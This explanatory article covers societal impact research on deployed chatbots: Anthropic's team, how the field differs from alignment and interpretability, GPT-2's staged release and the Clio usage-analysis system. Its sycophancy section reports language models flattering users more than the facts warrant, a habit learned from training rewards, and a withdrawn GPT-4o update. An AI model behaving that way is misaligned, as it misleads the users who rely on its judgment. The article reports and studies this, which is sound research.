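# Societal Impact Research on Deployed Language Models

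## What societal impact research is

Societal impact research is the study of how AI systems in use affect people, groups and institutions. Researchers study how people use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and how that use affects work, wellbeing, judgment and opinion. Most studies examine deployed models, meaning models that people outside the developer already use. The field is one strand of AI safety research. Two related fields, alignment and interpretability, focus on the models themselves. Alignment researchers try to make a model's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend, and interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal computations.

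Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a Societal Impacts team that measures Claude's effect on "how people think, work, and relate to one another". To study work, researchers record which tasks people give to a model, then look for changes in hiring, output and skill. Some of these effects would take years to appear. Anthropic (2026), in *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, points out that paralegals and junior analysts become experts partly by doing junior tasks, and that nobody knows how people will become experts if models take over those tasks. Studies of wellbeing and relationships deal with companionship, comfort and dependence. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on December 2, covers about 2,000 Claude users. Their wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

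Judgment and belief need to be studied separately from well-being, because a person can feel fine while checking less and less of what a model says. Another concern is that if a large part of a population consults the same few models, its beliefs, writing style and ways of solving problems may converge. Researchers who work on persuasion and politics study whether models can change people's opinions, either because someone intends it or as a side effect of giving advice. Those who work on bias study whose views a model passes on and whom it treats worse.

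The last area is misuse in real traffic, rather than misuse that testers imagine beforehand. *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile of the Anthropic team for The Verge, describes how the researchers found a network of bots trying to write search-engine spam with the free version of Claude. The company's own safety classifiers had not detected the network.

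### From training to release

Findings about how people use a model can change it only at certain stages. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), and the model learns to predict what comes next. Post-training then shapes how it answers, using example answers and scores for its responses. Some of those scores come from people, and many more come from a preference model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then runs offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared inputs without real users. Some may be launch-blocking tests, which the model must pass before release. The developer may also run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one and comparing their behavior. The developer releases the model with a system card, a document that reports the developer's tests and the known risks. After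 release, developers post-train the model further and swap in the new version, often under the same product name. They can also change the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, or the filters around the model, without retraining anything. A study of users can therefore lead to new training examples, a different way of scoring answers, an added test, a delayed release or a change to the product, or it can lead only to a blog post.

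### How it differs from alignment and interpretability

| | Societal impact research | Alignment research | Interpretability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | People, groups and institutions | A model's aims and behavior | A model's internal computations |
| Usual evidence | Usage records, surveys, interviews, experiments on people | Tests of behavior, training experiments | Measurements of activity inside the network, and deliberate changes to it |
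| Timing | Mostly after release | Mostly during training and before release | Whenever researchers have access to the internals |
| Failure in view | People or institutions end up worse off | The model acts against what its developers or users intend | The model's inner workings do not fit its outward behavior |

A model can do exactly what its user asks and still leave people worse off. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a set of interviews that an AI interviewer held with Claude users, a lawyer in Israel described using AI to review contracts faster and wondered about losing the ability to read without it. If the contract reviews are excellent, alignment researchers and people studying the model's internals would find nothing to correct. Someone would have to follow lawyers over time to learn whether their own reading was getting worse. A more reliable model can even make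 some harms more likely, such as job loss. In the same interviews, a technical support specialist in the United States described being laid off by an employer that wanted an AI system to do the job.

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this point into a testing scheme, which *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarizes as three layers. Capability evaluation tests the technical parts in isolation, which can give early warning of harm but not sufficient evidence of it. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on society, institutions, the economy and the environment, including those that emerge only at scale, such as political polarization. Most alignment and interpretability work falls in the capability layer. *Unaccountable Delegation,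 Fading Skills* (2026) applies the same layers to AI agents in the workplace. In one of its examples, AI-generated targets can alter how managers evaluate and direct their staff, which affects people who may never use the system.

Evidence about people is harder to get than evidence about models. Developers hold records of millions of conversations, too many for anyone to read, so researchers rely on an automated grader, a language model that reads each conversation and sorts or scores it. A facet is a question the grader answers about every conversation in a sample, such as what the topic is or what the user's goal is. Conversations with similar answers to a facet form a cluster, which researchers name and briefly describe.

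These records end when the conversation ends. Miles McCain of the Societal Impacts team told Field that researchers are left guessing at the actual effect on society because they cannot see what people do with the output. Surveys and interviews fill some of the gap, but people choose whether to answer and may misjudge themselves. Observational studies make it hard to establish cause and effect, because they record what people do and how they fare without assigning them to conditions. If heavy users of a chatbot turn out to be lonelier, for example, the loneliness may have come first. A randomized experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. Few such experiments last long enough to detect a slow loss of skill.

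The published literature focuses much more on models than on people or deployed systems. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, 1.1% included studies of people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. This imbalance is partly due to Silva's narrow definition of safety, which puts most work on social harm under ethics. The count also leaves out company publications, where much of the research on real users appears. But even among the ethics papers, only 10.5% included studies of people and 4.8% drew on deployed systems.

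### Flattery as a worked example

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with or praising users more than the facts warrant. All three strands study it, with different tools.

Interpretability researchers look for flattery inside the network. They usually find a feature, a pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept, then strengthen or weaken it and watch how the model's answers change. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported a feature for sycophantic praise in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened it, the model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented a well-known saying. So, at least in that model, flattery has a location that researchers can monitor and adjust. The feature alone doesn't show how often users encounter flattery.

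An alignment researcher traces a chat model's flattery to the rewards used in training. Suppose that human raters compare two replies to a weak business plan, one kind and one accurate, and slightly more of them pick the kind one. The preference model learns this leaning, and post-training repeatedly pushes the chat model toward whatever the preference model scores highly, until flattery becomes a habit, though nobody asked for it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Alignment researchers can address this with better scores and a test that catches the habit before release. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after the flattering version had already reached users.

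Societal impact researchers start from real conversations between people and models. To study flattery, for example, a researcher can use an automated grader to mark conversations in which the model gives more praise than is deserved, then check whether this happens more with relationship advice than with computer code. The researcher also studies how the praise affected people. Anthropic has some evidence on this from a study of disempowerment, meaning conversations that may weaken a person's hold on their own beliefs, values or decisions. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favorably in the moment, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the output. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed this difference. Although the study was not only about flattery, it bears directly on training, because a developer who collects ratings at the end of a pleasant exchange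 may be rewarding answers that users come to regret.

Projects often fall into more than one of these categories. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. This finding is about models, but its importance depends on how people tend to write to them.

### Who does the work

Anthropic has the most visible program. In December 2026, its *Research* page listed 30 posts by Societal Impacts and 28 by Economics, compared with 50 by Alignment and 35 by Interpretability. Its *Economics* page describes a team that tracks AI use across the economy through the Anthropic Economic Index and funds outside research. The post counts make the operation look larger than it is, though. When Field visited in late 2025, Societal Impacts had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. The team began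 with one researcher, Deep Ganguli.

In 2026 Anthropic brought its Societal Impacts, Economic Research and Frontier Red Team groups together in a new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. Anthropic also hired Zoë Hitzig, previously at OpenAI, to connect the economics work to model training and development, which suggests that this connection needed deliberate effort. Most members of the Societal Impacts team told Field they would like their research to be used more to improve Claude directly.

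Field found no direct counterpart to Anthropic's team at its big competitors, including OpenAI and Meta, but competitors do some of this work. OpenAI has an Economic Research team, and its *Research and analysis* page collects the company's reports on how people use ChatGPT, adoption in particular countries and productivity in firms. Google DeepMind's researchers contributed the three-layer scheme for evaluation. Microsoft entered a partnership with AISI in May 2026 that includes research on societal resilience and tests of dangerous capabilities.

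AISI, which the British government set up in November 2023, is the main government body in the field. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, two of which concern societal impact. Societal Resilience covers what happens as advanced systems spread through economic and social structures, and Human Influence covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives. The other four are cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. AISI also has a Societal Impacts team. It has a narrower mandate than Anthropic's team of the same name, since it studies "high-impact societal risks" and not the effects of AI in general. AISI's monitoring priorities include fraud, instability in financial markets and emotional dependence on AI companions.

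University researchers run many of the experiments on people, but they lack data on real use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold this data. Outsiders can work from what the companies choose to publish, which often addresses the companies' own questions, or from public datasets that skew toward casual use. The companies' researchers have the data but less independence. Ganguli told Field that leadership had always backed the team, including on findings that reflect badly on Claude, but the team's work is subject to Anthropic's approval, and outsiders can check little of it without the data. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later reports from developers and others, and attributed gaps in the reporting to both incentives and technical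 difficulty.

### The dispute over whether it is safety work

Anthropic counted this research as safety work from early on. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) lists "Societal impacts and evaluations" as one of six directions in its safety research, after topics such as mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot easily judge). The statement gives two reasons to fear advanced AI. A highly capable system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Rapid progress might also disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power, which could be catastrophic in itself and would make it harder to develop AI with care.

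Even then, societal impacts work did not fit neatly into Anthropic's research categories. The same document divides the company's research into capabilities, methods for aligning models, and the science of checking whether those methods work. It puts interpretability in the third category but does not place societal impacts in any of them. Its examples of societal work were tests of models, such as probing for offensive outputs, because Claude had only begun to reach users. Once there were thousands and then millions of conversations, the team began studying records of use and built Clio to analyze them without reading them one by one. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists "the technical problems of AI safety" as one goal and prosperity and human flourishing as another. Much of what Societal Impacts studies seems to belong under the second.

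Some prominent figures hold that preventing catastrophe must come first. Silva quotes and criticizes two of them. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the prospect of machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence a "more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". It is hard to dispute that such catastrophes would be worse than social harms, but to conclude that researchers should put catastrophic risk first, one also has to assume that more work on that risk would lower it appreciably and that social harms have no bearing on it. Anthropic rejected the second assumption in its 2023 statement, which treats social disruption as making careful development harder.

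According to the same statement, if alignment turns out to be easy, the main remaining dangers are larger versions of present ones, such as deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic expected that labs, universities and civil society would then have to do a great deal of research on them. If alignment is very hard, studying chatbot users will not protect people from misaligned AI. How much this research matters therefore depends in part on how hard alignment is, which remains unsettled.

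*Societal impacts research has no timeline*, an essay addressed to the AI safety community, responds to a related objection. People who expect transformative AI very soon tend to treat this research as a luxury for those who expect it late. The essay argues that society has to adapt in any world where AI goes well, whether the change takes three months or thirty years, and that a shorter period leaves less time to prepare. It also questions whether the research would follow automatically once the technical problems were solved. This answers the objection about timing, but it does little to answer people who put catastrophe first, because the essay expressly sets aside the world in which AI goes badly, which is the one they are trying to prevent.

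Researchers in AI ethics have a different complaint, that they were doing this kind of work first. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru documented unequal error rates in face analysis in 2018, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a health-care algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for care. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the dispute as two arguments. The "distraction argument" is that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms that marginalized people already suffer. The "scoping argument", made by engineers, is that calls for justice or inclusivity are difficult to turn into changes in model training. Societal impact research inside a company partly answers the engineers, because it produces measurements that a developer can turn into tests. Critics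 in ethics may find it less satisfactory, since the company decides which harms to measure.

Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both. Silva found that 6.4% of the papers accepted in 2025 were about safety, up from 0.5% five years earlier, and that safety papers had come to outnumber ethics papers. The share of safety papers that mention any harm to people or social groups stayed near 11%, compared with 78% for ethics papers. Silva takes this as evidence that the field leaves out the people whom AI already harms, especially Black communities. The same data also pose a problem for the safety camp, because only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although many researchers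 pursue interpretability and alignment training with those dangers in mind.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) mapped 3,550 papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend joint work on these problems over confrontation, avoidance or polite coexistence. Some joint work already exists. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety research that treats AI systems as parts of larger social systems, and one of its co-authors, Victoria Krakovna, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others.

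In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety work as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They observe that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, yet talk as though the field covered only catastrophic risks from future systems or were a branch of safety engineering. They argue that people would do better to adopt the broad definition, whether or not it matches current usage, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding, who works with whom and whom governments consult, and because a broad field would have to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

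Under this definition, bias, privacy and economic harm all count as safety topics. The definition does not say how much effort each deserves, so someone who ranks extinction first could still accept it. It also excludes some of what a societal impacts team does, because a project must aim to reduce harm, and a survey of what people hope to get from AI may not. The investigation that uncovered the spam network clearly qualifies, and Field reports that Anthropic stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse as a result.

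## GPT-2: social effects and a staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with a page of fairly coherent text, but declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it was not a chatbot. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company released the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

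According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI only adopted the idea of a "staged release" in May, planning to publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the last stage on November 5.

| Date (2019) | Size of released model | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Published a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Published samples of text from all four models and a simple detector; began sharing the two largest models with partners |
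| August 20 | 774 million | Published a first report and a template for sharing agreements |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Published a stronger detector and an updated report |

Four outside groups studied the larger GPT-2 models before the public could use them. Cornell University tested how readers responded to the text. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection of generated text. The updated report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), includes results from only Cornell and CTEC. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without the company's approval, but OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Stanford's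 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not have to fear losing access over unflattering results.

### What the studies found

Cornell researchers first asked people to judge GPT-2's continuations of a New York Times article, after someone had selected the most readable ones. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger models' stories credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article.

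A follow-up study used stories that no person had selected, to come closer to mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of a Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

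That last comparison mattered a good deal in November, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With 200 readers per model, the survey could easily miss a real difference, and the Cornell researchers expected this one to become significant in a larger sample. They also surveyed the models one after another, so readers were not randomly assigned to a model. Anyone running a propaganda campaign would presumably use only the best stories, and the full model's best stories did better than its average suggests. Nineteen of its readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

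Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some called a story fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. Evidence on whether such stories change opinions was published a year after the release. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from human text, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Brundage worked at OpenAI. The finding is only partly reassuring because, as the Cornell researchers pointed out in an article for Brookings, Russia's Internet Research Agency had been trying to entrench attitudes in 2016, not change them.

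CTEC asked whether extremists could adapt the model. Its researchers collected white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, including manifestos by mass shooters and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each collection, training it further on that small body of text, and generated about 50 passages from each resulting model. The passages used the vocabulary of their sources, and a sorting program could largely separate them by ideology. There were lapses, such as a passage from the white supremacist model that attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to Islam. CTEC had not yet tested whether the propaganda would convince anyone. Its report also did not compare model sizes, so OpenAI could not use it to judge how much danger the last step of the release would add.

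Detectors worked moderately well. OpenAI tested its simple detector on an even mix of human and GPT-2 text, and it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 chose each word from its 40 most likely candidates, which makes the text more predictable, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. The stronger detector released in November was right about 95% of the time on the full model. But OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, because most text online comes from people. If 100 of 10,000 posts are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and synthetic posts will catch 95 of the synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 posts by people. CTEC found that fine-tuning made the text harder to detect, at least for Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI. But Grover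 almost never mislabeled human text, so even a few flagged posts from one network could justify suspicion.

To study bias, OpenAI's researchers gave the model short openings and sorted at least 100 continuations of each. GPT-2 usually described a "criminal" as male. Male victims were more often shot or beaten, while female victims more often suffered sexual violence or domestic abuse. It mostly described police suspects as "white" or "black" and associated "God" with Christianity. An opening in Bangla tended to produce English or gibberish. The full model handled other scripts somewhat better than the 774-million-parameter version, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two in gender, racial or religious bias. They reported the findings in a model card, a short document warning users about the model's limits, and did not retrain the model.

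OpenAI also looked for actual misuse, mostly by watching public forums where people had previously organized disinformation or harassment. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, particularly for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written code to do so. They showed little technical understanding. Much of the discussion seemed to follow the press coverage in February and had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring would miss states and sophisticated criminal groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

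### Did the findings justify the release?

OpenAI published five findings with the final release, only two of which were reasons to release the model. The full model's output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which made the company "more inclined to release" it, and there was no strong evidence of misuse. The other three findings were that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, that detecting its output was hard, and that there were no good standards for studying bias. The report added that people were already using the smaller models for writing, programming and games.

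The credibility argument depends on what the full model is compared with. In August, in the post that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that research on the credibility of synthetic text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". Eleven weeks later, it used that version as the baseline for judging the full model. By this reasoning, a developer could release a long series of models, each only a little more convincing than the one before, without any single increase being large enough to justify withholding a model.

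The absence of observed misuse is also weak evidence, because the public did not have the full model and the next largest had been out for less than three months. The monitoring does support Solaiman and colleagues' narrower conclusion that unskilled and moderately skilled actors were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had feared.

OpenAI said in August that a partner's results or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its release plan. It never said what result would be bad enough, which developers' release frameworks now try to specify for certain risks. OpenAI released the full model even though its own detector fell well short of the accuracy it thought practical use required. A clear case of serious misuse would probably have caused a delay. But the benefit of further delay was shrinking because other groups could already build similar models. By August OpenAI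 had spoken to more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

By OpenAI's account, the research affected the release. The Cornell scores made the company more willing to publish the full model, and the detection and bias work produced tools and warnings to accompany it. There is less reason to think that the research determined whether OpenAI would release the model at all. OpenAI also helped produce the findings, chose the partners and made the decision, so its judgment was not independent.

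### The argument over withholding it

Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had given selected news outlets access to a demonstration while denying researchers the full model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, did not deny that the company had sought coverage. In an interview recorded on the day of the announcement (80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*), he compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that opens its press campaign by admitting that the mower leaks. The hope was that reporters would discuss the risks as well as the achievement. His colleague Amanda Askell added that explaining the decision openly let people see the reasoning even if they disagreed with it. Her argument answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of self-promotion,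 since frightening coverage can publicize the company as well as the risks.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for open research in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient. Zhang wrote that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could check and build on one another's work, and that if a leading lab stopped sharing, others might follow. Zhang also thought the danger was overstated. OpenAI had hand-picked its samples, and in the best-known one, about unicorns, the animals had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang argued that the best defense against a deceptive technology is for everyone to know about it, and that Photoshop did little damage because people learned to distrust photographs. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

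The Cornell surveys are some evidence against the Photoshop argument, because readers who noticed errors often believed the story anyway. But few of them would have had reason in 2019 to suspect that a machine wrote it, so the surveys could not show how people behave once synthetic text is familiar.

The most practical objection was that others could easily replicate the model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good for this reason, though it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking with other researchers. Two students at Brown University did publish a copy, partly to show that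 it could be done.

Opinion about the episode remains divided, even among people who have worked at OpenAI. In 2025 the company described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left, said the caution had nothing to do with sudden leaps and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. Nolan reports that Brundage objected most to the implied burden of proof, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Clark comes closer to regretting the timing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark as saying that one can be right about what is coming and still be unlikely to time it correctly. Willison noted that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 by then.

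### Why developers stopped doing this

OpenAI could run the experiment because it had the same model in four sizes and no GPT-2 customers waiting for the largest. It also kept control of the unreleased versions, which developers can't always do. In 2022, Stability AI tried a similar approach with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering access through its own servers first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the model 12 days later, and estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

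The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that other developers mostly chose to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, through its own servers. A developer that runs the model can see how people use it, whereas people ran GPT-2 on their own computers and OpenAI could only search forums to learn how they used it. The developer can also change the model after release, though the public may encounter a problem before the developer fixes it.

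Since 2019, no major developer appears to have delayed a language model's release to study its effects on readers, its biases or its use by extremists. The nearest parallel is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* called it the first system since GPT-2 that a major developer had deemed too dangerous for the public. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to find and repair flaws in their software. Later in 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the critic Gary Marcus likened this sequence to GPT-2's release and accused Anthropic of manipulating the media. Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, but that evidence came from tests of the model's hacking ability rather than studies of people.

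## Clio: studying conversations without reading them

A company that runs a chatbot cannot easily have staff read the conversations, because people share medical, legal and business details and send millions of messages a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that the work would also be repetitive and sometimes distressing. Developers often don't know what to look for either, since tests before release cover only harms someone has already imagined.

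Anthropic built Clio to get around these problems. Claude reads the conversations, and researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them, much as Google Trends shows what people search for without showing who searched. Anthropic published the system in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose a user named Rosa rents a flat above a bakery in a small town, and her landlord wants to raise the rent by 30%. She tells Claude her name and address, asks whether the increase is legal and gets help writing a letter objecting to it. She then asks for a soup recipe.

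Anthropic samples conversations for a study at random. It either picks whole conversations, which gives each the same chance of selection, or picks individual replies by Claude and keeps the conversation around each one, which favors long conversations. The published results leave out business customers. Researchers can narrow a sample further by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it is about US politics.

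Claude then answers each facet the researchers wrote. Anthropic originally used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, because this step runs once per conversation. For the facet about the user's overall request, the model might answer that the user wants to write to a landlord objecting to a rent increase. Anthropic instructs the model to use at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details, so Rosa's name, the town and the bakery should all disappear at this point, and the soup recipe probably will too. Other facets yield a category or a number, such as the language of the conversation or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is, which would be 1 for Rosa's conversation. An ordinary program, rather than Claude, counts the messages.

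The next step groups similar answers. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space. An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into k groups. It starts with k centers, assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Rosa's summary might be near one about a broken boiler and another about a withheld deposit. Researchers choose k based on the sample size, and it can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret because someone running many accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

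A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster and describes it in two sentences. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the name fits the group and sets it apart from its neighbors. The model might name Rosa's cluster "Draft letters to landlords about rent and repairs".

The cluster has to pass two checks before any researcher sees it. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so it would discard Rosa's if only a handful of tenants had written such letters. Claude also rates each name and description for privacy, from 1 for text that could identify a person to 5 for entirely general text. A 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and Clio removes anything lower. Rosa's cluster would get a 5, but a description that mentioned the bakery would fail.

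Thousands of clusters are still too many to browse, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighboring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories, merges the ones that overlap and assigns each cluster to the best match. The number of clusters shrinks by the same ratio at each level, so a three-level hierarchy might go from 1,000 clusters to about 100 categories and then to 10. Rosa's cluster might come under "Help with housing problems", which might come under "Give legal and practical advice".

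A researcher can now find the cluster on a map or in a tree, see how many conversations it contains, and break it down by language or length, but cannot open Rosa's conversation or learn whether she sent the letter. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Anthropic staff checked the steps by hand. They read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by the company's safety systems, and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers also scored how concerning each conversation was, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. They then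 checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test the whole process at once, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio then grouped the conversations and matched the groups to the topics. It assigned 94% of the conversations to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the topics.

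The 94% figure probably overstates how well Clio does on real traffic, because Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, and the researchers supplied the list of correct topics for the final step. When Clio generated its own top categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

In a privacy test of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After the summary step, about 1.5% did, and none of the final cluster descriptions did. However, Anthropic measured this with the same Claude-based check that Clio uses to filter clusters, which was right on 98% of 1,237 prepared examples. Clio's protections are also rules of thumb with no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that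 an attacker could extract details of synthetic medical chats from a local copy of the system. Outside testers whom Anthropic invited in 2026, though, could not identify anyone from the results it was about to publish.

### What people used Claude for

The first large study covered a million conversations from one week in October 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at more than 10%. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the system, put teaching and learning at more than 7% and business strategy and operations at nearly 6%. The thousands of smaller clusters included dream interpretation, crossword hints, disaster preparedness, games of Dungeons & Dragons run by Claude, and requests to count the r's in "strawberry".

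A separate analysis compared about 2.3 million conversations across languages. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than average to be about elder care, and economic and social issues came up more often in languages other than English. This analysis used the sampling method that favors long conversations, so its proportions can't be compared directly with those of the first study.

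These results describe Claude's free users and individual subscribers in late 2024, who may differ considerably from the users of other chatbots. No major developer had previously published such a detailed analysis of its own assistant's traffic. Anthropic later used Clio to track which occupational tasks people bring to Claude.

### Finding misuse

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio for safety work, according to its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* This version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check on clusters. A small number of authorized staff can trace its results to individual accounts and read conversations that appear to break the rules.

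The spam network that Field described was one of Clio's early finds. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Clio also turned up a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some conversations that a search for matching text would have missed. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases after staff had investigated them, and did not let Clio ban anyone automatically.

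Staff also used Clio when they expected trouble but didn't know what form it would take. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and staff ran Clio on conversations in which it did so. In the months before that year's US general election, Claude picked out conversations with any connection to American politics or voting, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

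The monitoring could not rule out that something worse had happened. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use against a single case of extreme misuse. People can also hide their intentions or split a harmful project between several models.

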